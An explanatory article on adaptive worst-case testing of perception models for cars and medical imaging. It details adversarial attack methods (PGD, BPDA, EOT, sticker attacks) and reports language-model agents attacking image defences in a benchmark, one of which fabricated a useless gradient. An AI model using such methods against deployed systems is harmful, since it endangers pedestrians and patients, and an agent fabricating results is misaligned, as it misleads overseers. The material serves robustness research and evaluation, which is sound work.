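# Adaptive worst-case testing of perception models in autonomous driving and medical imaging

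## Why is a good test score not enough?

A perception model is trained to turn sensor or scanner data into labels, boxes, outlines, tracks or images. Cars use them to find pedestrians and other vehicles in camera, radar and lidar data (lidar measures distance with laser pulses). Hospitals use them to flag disease on a scan, outline organs, or build the image from the scanner's raw signal. Developers usually judge a perception model by its score on a test set, which contains labelled examples that they kept out of training.

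In adaptive worst-case testing, the tester searches for inputs on which a particular model fails, and adjusts the search in response to that model and its defences. The term covers two practices. In adaptive attacks, the tester imitates an opponent who knows the model and its defence. In adaptive stress testing, the tester looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that makes a system fail. Both exist because a high test score leaves considerable uncertainty about a model's failures, and one can calculate roughly how much.

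### A car and a hospital queue

A pedestrian detector in a car takes in camera frames, often together with radar or lidar, and outputs boxes, each with a label and a confidence value. Planning software uses the boxes to decide whether to brake, without a person reading them first, so a miss can kill someone within seconds.

A chest X-ray model that sorts scans by urgency has a slower effect. It gives each scan a score, worklist software moves high-scoring scans to the top of the queue, and a radiologist reads them in that order. The radiologist still reads every scan, so a miss causes a delay, in which a patient with a collapsed lung waits behind routine check-ups. The harm depends on the length of the queue and on whether staff have come to treat a low score as an all-clear.

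Testers can count failures at two levels. At model level, they count errors in the model's output, such as a missing box or a low score on an urgent scan. At system level, they count failures of the whole vehicle or clinical process. The two counts can differ greatly. For example, a tester counting only missed detections would have recorded a success in March 2018, when an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators at the NTSB, the US agency for transport accidents, found that the driving system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her first as a vehicle, later also as an unknown object and as a bicyclist, and tracked her until the crash without correctly predicting her path. With 1.2 seconds left, the system determined that a collision was imminent and that braking could not prevent it. Uber had designed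 the system not to brake hard just to reduce the severity of a crash, and relied on the human operator, who had been looking down towards her phone.

The Tempe case also involves the operating domain, which is the set of conditions a product's maker intends it for, such as roads and weather for a car or scanners and patient groups for a hospital model. Uber had built its system to drive itself only on premapped, designated routes, and the crash happened on one of them. But there was no crosswalk at that spot, and WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes the investigators: "The system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians." Pedestrians were not rare there. Three months later, at the NTSB's request, the city counted 66 in a day along about 500 feet of the road, although a nearby musical event probably raised the number.

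### What a clean test run can prove

Suppose a model passes all of n independent test cases. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n for n above 30, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A model with a failure rate above 3/n would fail at least once in more than 95% of such test runs, so 3/n is the 95% upper bound. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) presented this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to fellow surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero deaths in their series of keyhole operations.

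If a model passes all 10,000 test cases, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a service that reads a million scans a year would have 300 failures a year, and the test can't rule this out. If the model fails one of the 10,000 cases, the bound rises to about 4.7 in 10,000.

The bound assumes independent samples. Ten thousand video frames from a handful of drives amount to far fewer than ten thousand independent samples, because neighbouring frames show the same street, light and people. The bound is also looser for subgroups, which contain fewer samples. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, points out that the rule applies within an age or sex group just as it does to the whole trial. If 200 of the 10,000 scans came from portable machines, the bound for portable machines is 3 in 200, or 1.5%, which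 is fifty times looser than the bound for the full set.

Deaths are so rare per mile driven that demonstrating a self-driving car's safety takes a very large number of test miles. American roads saw 1.12 deaths per 100 million miles in 2015, according to Kalra (2017), in *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*, testimony to a congressional subcommittee by a RAND Corporation researcher. She concluded that self-driving cars would have to cover hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a trade-press account of RAND's work, says it would take 275 million miles without failure to show with 95% confidence a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This figure follows from the same rule as before, since 3 divided by 275 million is 1.09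 per 100 million.

All of this holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the test set. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US body that insurers fund, rates cars on whether they brake for a pedestrian dummy, which wears a black shirt and blue trousers in the standard test. The 2023 Honda CR-V earned an "advanced" rating in the night version. For IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), researchers drove the same model at 25 mph towards a dummy with reflective strips on its limbs and joints, in a pattern like that on roadworkers' clothing. Neither the CR-V nor a Mazda CX-5 slowed at all, whether the crosswalk was dark or lit. A Subaru Forester stopped in time in all but one run of the study, so not all such systems have this problem.

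IIHS could not explain the failures because it tested whole cars, and such tests cannot distinguish a perception model that missed the dummy from braking logic that discarded a detection. The failures still show how little the rating covered, since no number of extra runs with a dummy in a black shirt would have revealed the problem.

### What a worst-case search has to state

A search for failures is trivial without limits, because anyone can defeat a detector by painting over the lens. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within stated limits, so that a model gets it wrong. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual limit as D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where x is the natural input, x′ is the altered one, D measures how different they are, and ε is a small number. The changes that a test allows make up its perturbation set. For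 images, a common set allows every pixel value to change by at most ε. Other sets allow a sticker of fixed size, or any physically possible rain.

The limit on how much an image may be changed assumes that the correct answer stays the same. This is uncontroversial for a photograph of a stop sign changed by one brightness step. On an X-ray, the diagnosis may depend entirely on a faint shadow, so it seems wise to have a radiologist confirm that the correct answer hasn't changed.

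A threat model is a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. The attacker may want any error or a specific one. For example, an attacker who wants to delay treatment needs the model to score urgent scans as routine and gains nothing from the reverse. A white-box tester has access to the model's internals, while a black-box tester does not but may be allowed to query the model. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to assume the attacker has full knowledge of the defence, following the principle from cryptography that nobody should rely on keeping a design secret. They also call for a threat model when there is no attacker to consider, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false.

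With these pieces in place, one can define worst-case performance exactly. Let L be a loss that measures how wrong the model's output f(x′) is when the true answer is y. Carlini and colleagues define the worst-case loss as

E over (x, y) of [ max over x′ with D(x, x′) < ε of L(f(x′), y) ].

Worst-case testing takes the most damaging allowed change to each input and averages the results over inputs. An ordinary test score is the same kind of average without the maximum, and a few hundred or a few thousand samples are enough to estimate it well. The maximum is usually intractable, so testers approximate it with the strongest attack they have. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still handles correctly after the strongest attack tried on each. It can overstate the model's worst-case accuracy but not understate it, because a better attack may cause more failures. The attack success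 rate is the share of attempts in which an attack reaches its stated goal.

### Why random noise is no substitute

Adding random noise to the test images is a poor way to find failures, for two reasons. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure that occurs once in a billion. The other reason is geometric.

An image of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights that all have the same size w, some positive and some negative. A tester who knows the weights and can change each number by ε raises the numbers with positive weights and lowers those with negative ones. Each change adds wε, so the score moves by 150,528 × wε. If coin tosses choose the directions instead, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically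 moves by only the square root of 150,528 times wε, or about 388 × wε. The tester's change therefore moves the score about 388 times as far as a random change of the same size per pixel. Trying many random patterns does not help, because the chance that a given one moves the score even a tenth as far as the tester's change is below one in 10³⁰⁰.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy set out this linear argument and tested it on a logistic regression, which uses such a weighted sum, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Shifting each pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white, always in the damaging direction, raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. People can see a change of this size but still read the digits easily. In a related experiment, training a neural network on digits with random shifts of the same size barely helped.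 It got 86.2% of the adversarial digits wrong, against 89.4% for a network trained without the shifts.

The square root also appears in results for deep networks, even though they are not weighted sums. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved that random noise must be about √d times as large as the worst-case change to alter the label, where d is the number of input values. The proof covers linear classifiers and those whose boundaries between classes curve little enough. For photographs of the usual size, the factor is about 400. They also drew m directions at random and searched for the worst change within those. This reduces the factor to √(d/m), so a search over only 1% of the directions needs a change just ten times as large as the worst case. Measurements on three image networks were on average within about 10% of this formula. Even a tester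 with little control over the input can therefore find errors with much smaller changes by searching than by sampling at random.

The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) reports no consensus on why deep networks have such weak directions. Goodfellow and his co-authors blamed near-linear behaviour. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this idea directly and found that networks were markedly less linear along attack directions than along random ones, the opposite of what the linear account requires. The weighted sum is therefore best read as an illustration of why direction matters. The gap between searched and random changes has been measured in real networks and does not depend on this illustration.

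In medical imaging, accuracy under attack can change which model a hospital should prefer. *Generalizability vs. Robustness* (2018) compared networks that sort photographs of skin lesions into ten classes. InceptionV4 and the much smaller MobileNet tied at 80–81% accuracy on clean images, but under attack InceptionV4 lost 17 percentage points on average and MobileNet lost 25. InceptionV3 scored only 71% on clean images but lost just 7 points, which left it about level with InceptionV4. In the example shown, a melanoma, random noise only lowered the network's confidence, while every attack produced a confident wrong answer. These tests were fairly mild because they used transfer attacks, in which images are altered to fool separately trained models and then tested on the target network. Attacking each network directly would probably have lowered accuracy further.

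### Attackers and bad luck

A worst-case search can look for failures that an attacker could cause or failures that rare natural conditions could cause. The methods overlap, but the perturbation sets and the significance of a failure differ. For attacks, the set contains whatever the attacker can reach, and a single reliable failure matters, however improbable it would be by chance, because the attacker will deliberately exploit it. The set for natural failures contains conditions that arise without an attacker, and a failure matters in proportion to how often its conditions occur. Reflective strips on a roadworker's legs belong in this second set because people wear them every night and nobody designed them to defeat a car's sensors.

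Carlini and colleagues argue that if a powerful attacker cannot make a system misbehave, that is strong evidence that unforeseen randomness will not either. This seems right as long as the randomness stays inside the perturbation set. Resistance to small pixel changes is no evidence of resistance to reflective strips, which change the image a great deal. A successful pixel attack is even weaker evidence that random failures will occur. It proves that a failure exists, but the 388-fold gap means that camera noise might never trigger it in the life of the fleet. How likely an attack is remains a separate question.

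Research on attacks against learned classifiers goes back at least to 2004, but the modern field dates from 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues, and separately Battista Biggio and colleagues, described adversarial examples. According to Goodfellow and colleagues, Szegedy's group could find them reliably with a numerical optimiser, the changes to photographs were invisible to the eye, and one altered image often fooled several networks with different designs or training data. Goodfellow and colleagues' own 2014 paper added a method that needs only one gradient calculation, which made large-scale testing practical. By 2018 the technique had reached medical imaging. Many defences were published in the same years, but most were soon broken. Carlini and colleagues list more than a dozen papers from 2016 to 2019 that exposed faulty or incomplete evaluations. Evaluators frequently ran existing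 attacks at their default settings, which had been tuned against other defences. Some defences only scrambled the gradients that those attacks follow and left the failures in place. In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues therefore call above all for adaptive attacks, which are designed after the model and its defence are fixed, with knowledge of both.

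## How does an adaptive attack work?

Testers build most adaptive attacks from a few standard parts: a method for refining an altered image step by step, a loss function that guides the changes, and workarounds for defences that block this process. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adaptive attack as one that targets a finished defence and is restricted only by the threat model. If the defenders then change the defence, they need a new attack designed for it.

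Athalye and colleagues also object to threat models that cap the attacker's computing time. A model whose failure takes ten seconds to find is no more robust than one whose failure takes one second to find, because both failures exist.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It needs white-box access because the tester has to compute the gradient of the loss. The gradient lists how fast the loss changes as each pixel value increases slightly. Developers use gradients during training to adjust the model's weights, but the tester keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient to adjust the pixels.

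Suppose the perturbation set allows each pixel value to change by at most ε. The tester then proceeds as follows:

1. Start from a random image within the perturbation set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step α, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
4. Where a value has moved more than ε from the original, set it back to the limit.
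5. Return to step 2, and stop when further steps no longer raise the loss.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, give a general update formula, which for this perturbation set becomes

xᵢ₊₁ = Proj_B( xᵢ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵢ, y)) ).

Here xᵢ is the image after i steps, y is the true answer, ∇ₓL is the gradient, B is the perturbation set, and Proj_B is the clipping in step 4. A common limit for photographs is 8/255, or eight brightness levels on a scale of 0 to 255. With a step size of α = 2/255, a pixel can move from its original value to the limit in four steps, and later steps mostly move pixels between the upper and lower limits. Athalye and colleagues ran each attack for as many steps as it needed to converge, between 100 and 10,000.

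A single step was enough for the weighted sum in the previous section because its gradient is the same everywhere. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the image changes, so the tester has to keep recomputing it. Goodfellow and his co-authors proposed a one-step method to demonstrate the linearity of networks. In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues warn against relying on it. Many defences stop this method almost perfectly but still fail against other attacks.

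A tester may also want to know how small a change can fool the model. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for such a change by maximising L(x′, y) − λ‖x′ − x‖, where ‖x′ − x‖ is the size of the change and λ sets its weight. The tester repeats the search with different values of λ and keeps the smallest change that fools the model.

### Choosing the loss

PGD raises whatever loss the tester gives it, so a badly chosen loss can make an otherwise effective attack fail. Testers usually start with cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the true answer. When the model is extremely confident in that answer, p is so close to 1 that the gradient shrinks towards zero and can be smaller than the rounding errors. A loss based on the gap between the raw scores of the true class and its nearest rival avoids this problem.

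*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that searches for the best attack on a given defence. The program selected cross-entropy less often than losses based on gaps between scores. Yao and colleagues point out that training a model against cross-entropy attacks can make it resilient to that loss but not to others.

Tramèr and colleagues describe a deeper problem, which they call an inconsistent loss, where a higher loss does not mean a more successful attack. For example, suppose a pedestrian detector produces two overlapping boxes around the same person, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, and the car reacts to any box above 0.5. A tester who minimises the average confidence would prefer 0 and 0.6, which average 0.3, to 0.4 and 0.4, even though the car still reacts to the first pair and not to the second. Even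 a perfect search would therefore return the wrong image. Minimising the higher of the two confidences fixes this.

Some defences add a detector that rejects suspicious images, so the attack has to fool the model and the detector together. Tramèr and colleagues often got past such defences by changing the attack's objective. They picked a natural image from another class and altered the original image until its representation at an inner layer of the network matched the natural image's.

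### When rounding hides the gradient

A toy model takes the brightness of four pixels, a, b, c and d, each from 0 to 1. It computes the score 2a − b + c − 2d − 0.6 and reports a pedestrian if the score is zero or higher. As a defence, its developer rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before computing the score, hoping to remove small malicious changes. The tester may change each pixel by up to 0.08.

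Standard PGD fails because, with rounding, the score changes only when a pixel's rounded value changes. After a tiny change, 0.52 still rounds to 0.5, so the score stays the same and the gradient is zero for all four pixels. PGD therefore stays where it started. If it started from a random point, the attack amounts to one random guess, which would succeed about 2% of the time here and almost never on a full-size image.

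To get around this, the tester keeps the rounding when computing the score but ignores it when computing the gradient. The gradient then consists of the weights 2, −1, 1 and −2. To lower the score, the tester reduces the first and third pixels and raises the other two, each by 0.04 per step.

| | Pixel values | After rounding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.52, 0.38, 0.71, 0.24 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.3 |
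| After one step | 0.48, 0.42, 0.67, 0.28 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.7, 0.3 | 0.1 |
| After two steps | 0.44, 0.46, 0.63, 0.32 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.3 | −0.3 |

After two steps the model misses the pedestrian, and every pixel is still within the limit. The model was already vulnerable to this failure, and the rounding only made it harder to find.

Athalye and colleagues call this technique backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The tester runs the real defence on the forward pass, which computes the output. On the backward pass, which computes the gradient, the tester replaces the troublesome part of the defence with a smooth function that behaves similarly. In the toy example, this function is the identity, which returns its input unchanged. The gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. In their tests, using the substitute on both passes worked far less well or not at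 all.

Athalye and colleagues used BPDA with the identity on real defences by Guo and colleagues, who had tried five ways of cleaning up an image before classification. These included JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction, which stores each pixel value with fewer bits, much like the rounding above. Guo and colleagues had reported accuracy above 60% under attack for their strongest defences. Athalye and colleagues combined BPDA with averaging to attack the randomised defences, and they reduced the strongest defence's accuracy to 0% at the smallest perturbation budget Guo and colleagues had considered.

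The identity is not always a good substitute. A defence called thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Athalye and colleagues replaced each of the encoding's sudden jumps with a ramp on the backward pass. Accuracy under attack fell to 0%, compared with the 50% that the defence's developers had reported for the same limit. Yao and colleagues later compared several substitutes on a thermometer defence. The model kept 18.5% accuracy when the attack used the identity, and 3.7% when it used a small network trained to imitate the encoding.

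Athalye and colleagues call this way of blocking an attack "obfuscated gradients". They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on it. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially. They could not refute the claims for the other two, which both used adversarial training (training a model on adversarial examples).

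Several groups have tried a newer defence, which cleans images with diffusion models that generate images by removing noise. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), Kassis and colleagues showed that the robustness of these defences also collapses once the tester computes the gradients correctly and samples the randomness properly. Earlier testers had done neither, which inflated the reported robustness.

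### Averaging over random transformations

Many defences add randomness at the moment of use, for example by resizing each image by a random amount. A gradient computed for one draw shows how to fool the model for that draw, and by the next query the defence has drawn again. The tester can instead attack the average over draws. If r stands for the defence's random choice and f_r for the model under that choice, then

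∇ₓ E_r[ f_r(x) ] ≈ (1/n) · Σ ∇ₓ f_{rᵢ}(x), summed over n independent draws r₁ to rₙ.

In expectation over transformation (EOT), the tester samples the defence's randomness n times at each step of PGD, computes a gradient for each sample and follows the average. Random errors in the individual gradients partly cancel, so the error in the average shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of n. Athalye and colleagues found that ten samples per step gave useful gradients against a defence that randomly switches off parts of the network.

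Athalye and colleagues also used EOT against a defense by Xie and colleagues, which resized each image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels and padded it at random to 331, giving about 12,500 possible patterns. Xie's group tested an attack on a small fixed set of patterns, which left the model with 32.8% accuracy, and dismissed a broader attack as "computationally impossible". But an attacker doesn't need to try every pattern, because sampling at random at each step is enough. EOT reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model got the image wrong ten times out of ten.

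EOT can also be used to design attacks on physical objects. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a sticker could hide a stop sign from an approaching car. The sign will appear at many distances and angles and in changing light, so a pattern tuned to one view may fail in another. The tester therefore simulates the sticker under randomly drawn viewing conditions, averages the gradients and uses the average to update the sticker. The formula is the same as before, but the randomness now comes from the viewing conditions instead of a defence.

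The result depends on which viewing conditions the tester chooses. A sticker optimised over daylight views may not work at night. A high average success rate can also hide a stretch of road where the car recognises the sign, which might be enough for it to stop. It therefore makes sense to report success separately by distance and angle.

### Scoring each image by its worst attack

No single attack works best on every image, so testers usually run several. How they combine the results can greatly change the measured accuracy. Suppose a tester runs three attacks on 100 images that the model normally gets right. The first attack makes the model fail on images 1 to 30, the second on images 31 to 60, and the third on images 61 to 90. The model keeps 70% accuracy against each attack alone, so a tester who reports only the strongest attack would report 70%. But the model gets only ten images right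 under all three attacks, so its robust accuracy is at most 10%.

Athalye and colleagues recommend the second way of counting. Let c(a, x) be 1 if the model is still right after attack a on image x, and 0 otherwise. The right score is

mean over x of [ min over a of c(a, x) ], and not min over a of [ mean over x of c(a, x) ].

This matches what a white-box attacker can do, which is to try all three attacks on a private copy of the model and use whichever one works. The score may be too pessimistic if the attacker gets only one attempt and nobody can copy the model, and evaluators should state this in the threat model.

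### Checks that reveal a weak attack

When an attack fails, either the model is robust or the attack is poor. Several checks can tell these apart, most of them based on simple logic. For example, a white-box attacker has all the information a black-box attacker has and more, so white-box attacks should succeed at least as often. The checks below come from Athalye and colleagues and the 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues.

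| What the tester compares | What to expect from a sound attack | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Many small steps with one large step | Many steps succeed more often | The search is getting stuck |
| The white-box attack with attacks that use only the model's outputs, and with transfer attacks | The white-box attack succeeds more often, with few exceptions among single images | The defence hides the gradient |
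| Small and large perturbation sets | Success rises with size and reaches 100% once changes are unlimited | The attack is following a useless direction |
| The attack with random noise, 10,000 or more tries per image | Noise succeeds less often | The attack is missing failures close at hand |
| The chosen number of steps with twice as many | No further successes | The tester stopped too early |
| The defended model with the same model without its defence | The attack breaks the undefended model | The attack code contains a mistake |

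The check with large perturbations is especially useful because the correct result is known in advance. If the attacker can change every pixel by half the range from black to white, they can turn any image into the same uniform grey, and no model can do better than guessing. In the toy example, standard PGD starting from the original image would keep failing no matter how large the limit, which would immediately expose the problem.

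These warning signs sometimes appear in the defenders' own results. In the original evaluation of thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training, accuracy was 80% under a white-box attack but 67% under a transfer attack. The transfer attack was more effective even though it was built without access to the model, so the white-box attack, which had full access, must have been weak.

Carlini and colleagues advise against using their checklist as a pass-or-fail test. They expect that some completely ineffective defences would satisfy every item, and they note that some of the strongest known defences don't satisfy all of them.

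### Thirteen defences tested again

The advice changed how developers tested their defences. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences that developers tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To find out whether these better-tested defences were robust, the researchers selected thirteen from three leading conferences and circumvented all of them, although most had already been through some adaptive testing. In most cases, accuracy under attack fell to that of an undefended baseline model.

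The thirteen defences are not a random sample, since Tramèr and colleagues chose them to illustrate different ideas. But they fixed the list before they knew the results and reported on every defence in it. They contacted the developers of all thirteen, and all but one group replied and acknowledged that the attacks worked. Existing tools (PGD, BPDA, EOT and a few black-box methods) were enough, so the original testers had lacked a good procedure, not a new technique. They had often reused an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one.

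Tramèr and colleagues kept their own attacks as close as possible to plain gradient descent with a suitable loss, and added complications only when that failed. They group what they learned under six themes:

- Attack the whole defence, including any steps that process the image before it reaches the network. This mattered for seven of the thirteen.
- Look for the one or two components that matter and target those. Six of the defences combined several mechanisms, and defeating a part of them was enough.
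- Change the objective if another one is easier to pursue. Aiming for a particular wrong answer sometimes works better than aiming for any wrong answer. Six defences illustrate this.
- Make sure that a higher loss always means a stronger attack, as in the example of the two boxes. This arose with five defences.
- Try different search methods on the same loss. Black-box methods can work where the gradient is useless, and five defences called for a change of method or settings.
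- When a defence includes adversarial training, train with a strong attack. Three defences fell short here, and some combined defences turned out less robust than adversarial training alone.

Thermometer encoding had already shown the last of these problems. Its developers had trained the model against their own weak attack. Under the stronger attack by Athalye and colleagues, its accuracy fell from 80% to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding gave about 50%, so adding the encoding had made the model less robust.

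One of the thirteen defences, k-winners-take-all, shows why the search method matters. It keeps only the k largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are kept, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient is useless to an attacker, as intended. A tester can still query the model at many random points near the image and use the outputs to estimate the overall direction in which the loss rises. Yao and colleagues cite a result by Tramèr's group in which a black-box attack of this kind reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version of the model to 0.16%.

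Tramèr and colleagues claim only that nobody had shown the thirteen defences to work, not that the ideas behind them are worthless. Their result is still a strong reason not to take a developer's own adaptive test at face value. These developers knew about the earlier failures and had the code, and most had tried to attack their own work, yet independent testers with no stake in the defences found what they had missed. The problem also extends beyond images, as *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that none of twelve defences for language models withstood adaptive attacks.

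### How much of this can a program do?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they tested. If they are right, every serious robustness test needs a specialist, and a manufacturer that updates its model monthly would need one for each update.

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein released in 2020, runs the same four attacks on every model. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss based on score gaps. The third searches for the smallest change to the input that fools the model, and the fourth is a black-box attack based on random search. Yao and colleagues report that AutoAttack improved on the original results for many defences by up to 10%. AutoAttack needs no expert, but it is not adaptive in Athalye and colleagues' sense because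 its attacks are fixed in advance.

Yao and colleagues built Adaptive AutoAttack (A3) by breaking experts' hand-written attacks into search methods, losses, and changes to the network that make it easier to attack, such as BPDA or removing a layer. Given a new defence, A3 first looks for network changes that help a default attack. It then tries combinations of search method, settings and loss on a small batch of images, keeps the best quarter of them, and tests these on more images. After finding a good attack, it searches for another that works on the images where earlier attacks failed, which suits the per-image scoring rule.

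A3 was compared with AutoAttack on 24 defences, with BPDA added to AutoAttack to make the comparison fair. On ten of them, A3 turned a further 3.0% to 50.8% of the test images into adversarial examples, beyond those AutoAttack found. The largest gain was on a defence that rejects images when the model's confidence is low. Its robust accuracy was 77.6% against AutoAttack and 26.9% against a sequence of eight attacks from A3. Its developers' own attacks had reduced it to 31.6%.

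A3 and AutoAttack were about equally strong on the other fourteen defences. On five of these, leading models whose developers had improved adversarial training without adding a new kind of defence, the two tools' results differed by no more than a tenth of a percentage point. This suggests that a fixed set of attacks is often adequate for a model with a conventional structure, and that tailoring the attack matters most when the developers have added something unusual.

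Giving an attack too little computing time can make a model look more robust than it is. A k-winners-take-all model with adversarial training kept 64.9% accuracy against AutoAttack and 63.6% against A3 with its normal time limit. When Yao and colleagues allowed each attack up to 30 seconds per image, accuracy dropped to 17.7%.

Human experts still did better on some defences. On one of the thirteen defences Tramèr attacked, accuracy was 3.1% under A3 and zero under the handmade attack. Yao and colleagues say that they automated part of the process, and that automated methods could not invent a new kind of attack at the time.

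Language-model agents, which can read and write code, might fill this gap. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave agents the code of 75 image defences and asked them to produce adversarial examples for 1,000 images per defence. The team found 51 of the defences, all research code, by sifting more than 600,000 papers. The other 24 were published defences rewritten for a self-study course to be easy to analyse. An attack counted as a success if it cut accuracy to less than half its normal value.

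In the first results, from March 2025, success on simplified defences poorly predicted success on real ones. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the simplified defences but only about 13% of the real ones. (The. 13% is approximate because the paper gives the count as six of the 51 in one place and nine in another.) The best agent on real defences used the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 21% of them, but it broke only 54% of the simplified ones.

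The agents worked in four stages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in a usable form, obtained a gradient for 22, carried out a working one-step attack on 13 and completed a successful PGD attack on 11. Many failures had nothing to do with the defence itself. None of the agents broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of a software library, because they kept calling functions that did not exist in it. Other failures showed a lack of the skill that adaptive attacks require, as the agent never correctly identified a fix when a defence hid its gradient. In one case it made up a gradient, the sum of the input pixels, which was useless for the attack.

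Some of the real defences in the benchmark may be very hard for anyone to break, so the 21% should not be judged against a maximum of 100%. The five adversarially trained models in the A3 comparison kept between 57% and 63% accuracy under the strongest attacks in that study, within the same 8/255 limit that Carlini and colleagues used for photographs. A successful attack must cut a model's accuracy to half its normal level, which is at most 50%, so none of those attacks would count as a success.

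Agents improved quickly. The conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, July 2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences, and that the strongest ensemble of agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the simplified ones. *Auto-ART*, from April 2026, still lists the gap between simplified and real defences as open, but it gives the figures from March 2025. All these scores come from models more than a year old, so they probably understate what current agents can do.

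*Claudini* (2026) provides newer evidence on whether an agent can invent an attack instead of assembling known parts. Its agents repeatedly proposed, tested and revised their own algorithms for attacking language models, and outperformed more than 30 existing methods. This does not show that agents could do the same for a pedestrian detector or a scan reader, but it makes it hard to claim outright that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. For perception models, it is safer to conclude that programs can already do the routine work, but that a specialist who studies the particular defence may still find failures that AutoAttack, A3 or an agent missed.

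## How can a test search for failures that occur naturally?

Almost any car will crash if enough goes wrong at once, so a search for natural failures must consider how likely they are. Adaptive stress testing does this by looking for the most likely failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) presents the method and applies it to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that helps aircraft avoid mid-air collisions. The tester needs a simulator and a probability model of the disturbances, but no access to the internals of the system under test.

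### Disturbances as moves in a game

The method treats a simulated drive as a game against the system under test. At each time step, a program picks a disturbance, such as an error in the measured position of a pedestrian. In a medical test, it could pick patient movement or a change in scanner settings.

The simulator needs only a few functions. One resets it to the starting state. Another applies a disturbance, moves time forward by one step and returns the probability of that disturbance. The others check whether the run has ended and whether a failure has occurred. If xₜ is the disturbance at step t and sₜ is the state of the simulation, the aim is to

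maximise p(x₀ | s₀) · p(x₁ | s₁) · … · p(x_T | s_T), provided that the run ends in a failure.

The program that picks the disturbances uses reinforcement learning: it learns by trial and error to maximise a total reward. The tester sets the reward for each step to log p(xₜ | sₜ). The sum of these logarithms is the logarithm of the product of the step probabilities, so the failure with the highest total reward is also the most probable one. A run that ends without a failure receives a large penalty.

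For example, suppose a sensor tracks a pedestrian for four steps and has a 0.1 probability of missing them at each step, independently of the other steps. The car crashes if the sensor misses the pedestrian twice in a row. The penalty for a run without a crash is 100.

| Steps at which the sensor misses | Crash? | Probability of this exact run | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.6561 | −100.42 |
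| 2 | No | 0.0729 | −102.62 |
| 2 and 3 | Yes | 0.0081 | −4.82 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | Yes | 0.0009 | −7.01 |
| All four | Yes | 0.0001 | −9.21 |

The highest reward goes to a crash with exactly two misses, the most likely kind of crash. If the penalty were only 3, a run without any misses would score −3.42, higher than any crash, and the program would learn not to cause misses. Lee and colleagues also make the penalty grow with how far the run was from a failure. This helps early in the search, when no run has failed yet, because the program can distinguish a run that nearly failed from a harmless one.

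### How tree search finds the sequence

The toy example has only 16 possible runs, so a tester could try them all. This is impossible for a run with a hundred steps and a continuous range of disturbances at each. Lee and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of the sequences tried so far. Each iteration has four stages:

1. Start at the first time step and follow the tree. At each point, choose the disturbance with the highest value of Q + c·√(ln N / n). Here Q is the average total reward that followed this choice in earlier runs, n is the number of times the program has made it, and N is the number of visits to this point.
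2. On reaching a sequence that is not yet in the tree, add it.
3. Finish the run with random disturbances from the probability model.
4. Update the averages along the path, and save the sequence if its total reward is the best so far.

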